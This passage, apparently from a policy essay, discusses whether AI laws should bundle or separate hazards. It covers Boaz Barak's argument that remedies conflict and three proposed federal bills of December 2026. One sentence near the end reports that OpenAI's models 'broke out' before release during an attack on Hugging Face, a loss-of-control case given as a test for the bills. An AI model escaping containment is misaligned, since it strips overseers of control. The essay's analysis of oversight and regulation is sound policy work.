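A law that covers a single hazard needs its own supporters. The TAKE IT DOWN Act had the support of a senator, the First Lady and families who were willing to speak publicly. Environmental harm from AI has no comparable advocates in Washington, and federal documents seldom propose detailed measures against it. A broad law can include a hazard that has little political support alongside others that have more, as SB 53 did with loss of control. The loss-of-control provision might never have reached a vote as a separate bill.

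A cause shared by several harms can also go unregulated when each law deals with only one of them. The 48-hour rule for deepfakes, for example, does nothing about the race between companies. SB 53's whistleblower rules could help, because they protect safety staff who report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe from any of the listed hazards. A legislator writing a bill about deepfakes would have no reason to include such rules.

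A case can also start as misuse and end as loss of control. If a different agency enforces the law on each hazard, both agencies could reasonably think the other was responsible.

Remedies can also conflict, a problem Boaz Barak of Harvard and OpenAI considers in his Windows on Theory essay. Some dangers call for tighter control over AI, and others for wider distribution. A rule that keeps the best models from the public to protect us from terrorists might also help a would-be dictator, because a few people with exclusive access to powerful AI could use it to dominate everyone else.

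A law that reduces one risk can increase another. Suppose, using invented numbers, that restricting access to the best models cuts the risk of misuse from 10% to 6% but raises the risk that a small group seizes power from 5% to 8%. If the two harms are equally bad, the rule reduces the overall risk by one percentage point. If the second risk rises to 10% instead, the rule does more harm than good. A committee responsible only for misuse would see a four-point improvement in both cases.

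Barak thinks that cyberattacks and biological attacks need different treatment, though both are misuse. In cybersecurity, he expects AI to help defenders more than attackers, since a small hospital could have an AI agent install its security updates and watch its network all night. He therefore puts at least as much weight on giving defenders good models as on blocking attackers. He is less sure who gains in biology, where he would restrict what models will answer to give governments time to improve vaccines, disease detection and the screening of DNA orders. Trump's order tries to slow hackers somewhat by delaying a release and to help selected defenders by giving them early access. But it lets the government and a few companies choose those defenders.

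Barak works at OpenAI, which benefits from wide access to its models and so has a stake in this argument. The remedies still conflict, and each can undermine the other. Barak would also worry about open distribution if it gave attackers an advantage that defenders couldn't match.

His essay calls for restrictions "narrowly tailored to address specific measurable risks" rather than one big law, which is close to a case for unbundling. But he adds that someone must consider how each restriction affects the other dangers. He also guesses that if the arrival of advanced AI goes badly, a combination of setbacks will probably be the cause. In one of his examples, job losses turn the public against AI, a terrorist attack leads the government to restrict new models, and secret development then increases the danger of war. Laws on jobs, terrorism and arms races could each work fairly well and still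 leave that sequence possible.

### Three federal proposals in December 2026

By early December 2026, members of Congress had proposed three major bills to regulate the most advanced AI, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). None is law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The other powers they would grant differ, which affects the hazards each could address.

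| Proposal | Distinctive feature | Hazards it could address |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, as revised by Representative Lori Trahan | No binding federal safety standards | Catastrophic risks that tests can detect, if the regulator chooses to block a model |
| MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff | Approval before an advanced model's release | Misuse after release, and loss of control if testers can find the signs in time |
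| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Government evaluators inside companies, liability for models' unintended actions, possible limits on the growth of capabilities | Accidents and loss of control through liability, and several hazards at once through the limits |

The limits in the SAFE AI Act are unusual because they aim to slow AI progress, and several scenarios assume that AI will soon become much more capable. Slower progress would give hospitals more time to fix their software and researchers more time to work on control. It would also delay the benefits of better models. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start.

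The attack on Hugging Face is a useful test of all three. OpenAI's models broke out before they were released, so an approval required only for release would have come too late. Evaluators already working inside the company would have been more likely to notice the danger, and liability would have given OpenAI a stronger reason to prevent it. Neither would do much about lost jobs, because a model can pass every safety test and still replace junior staff.
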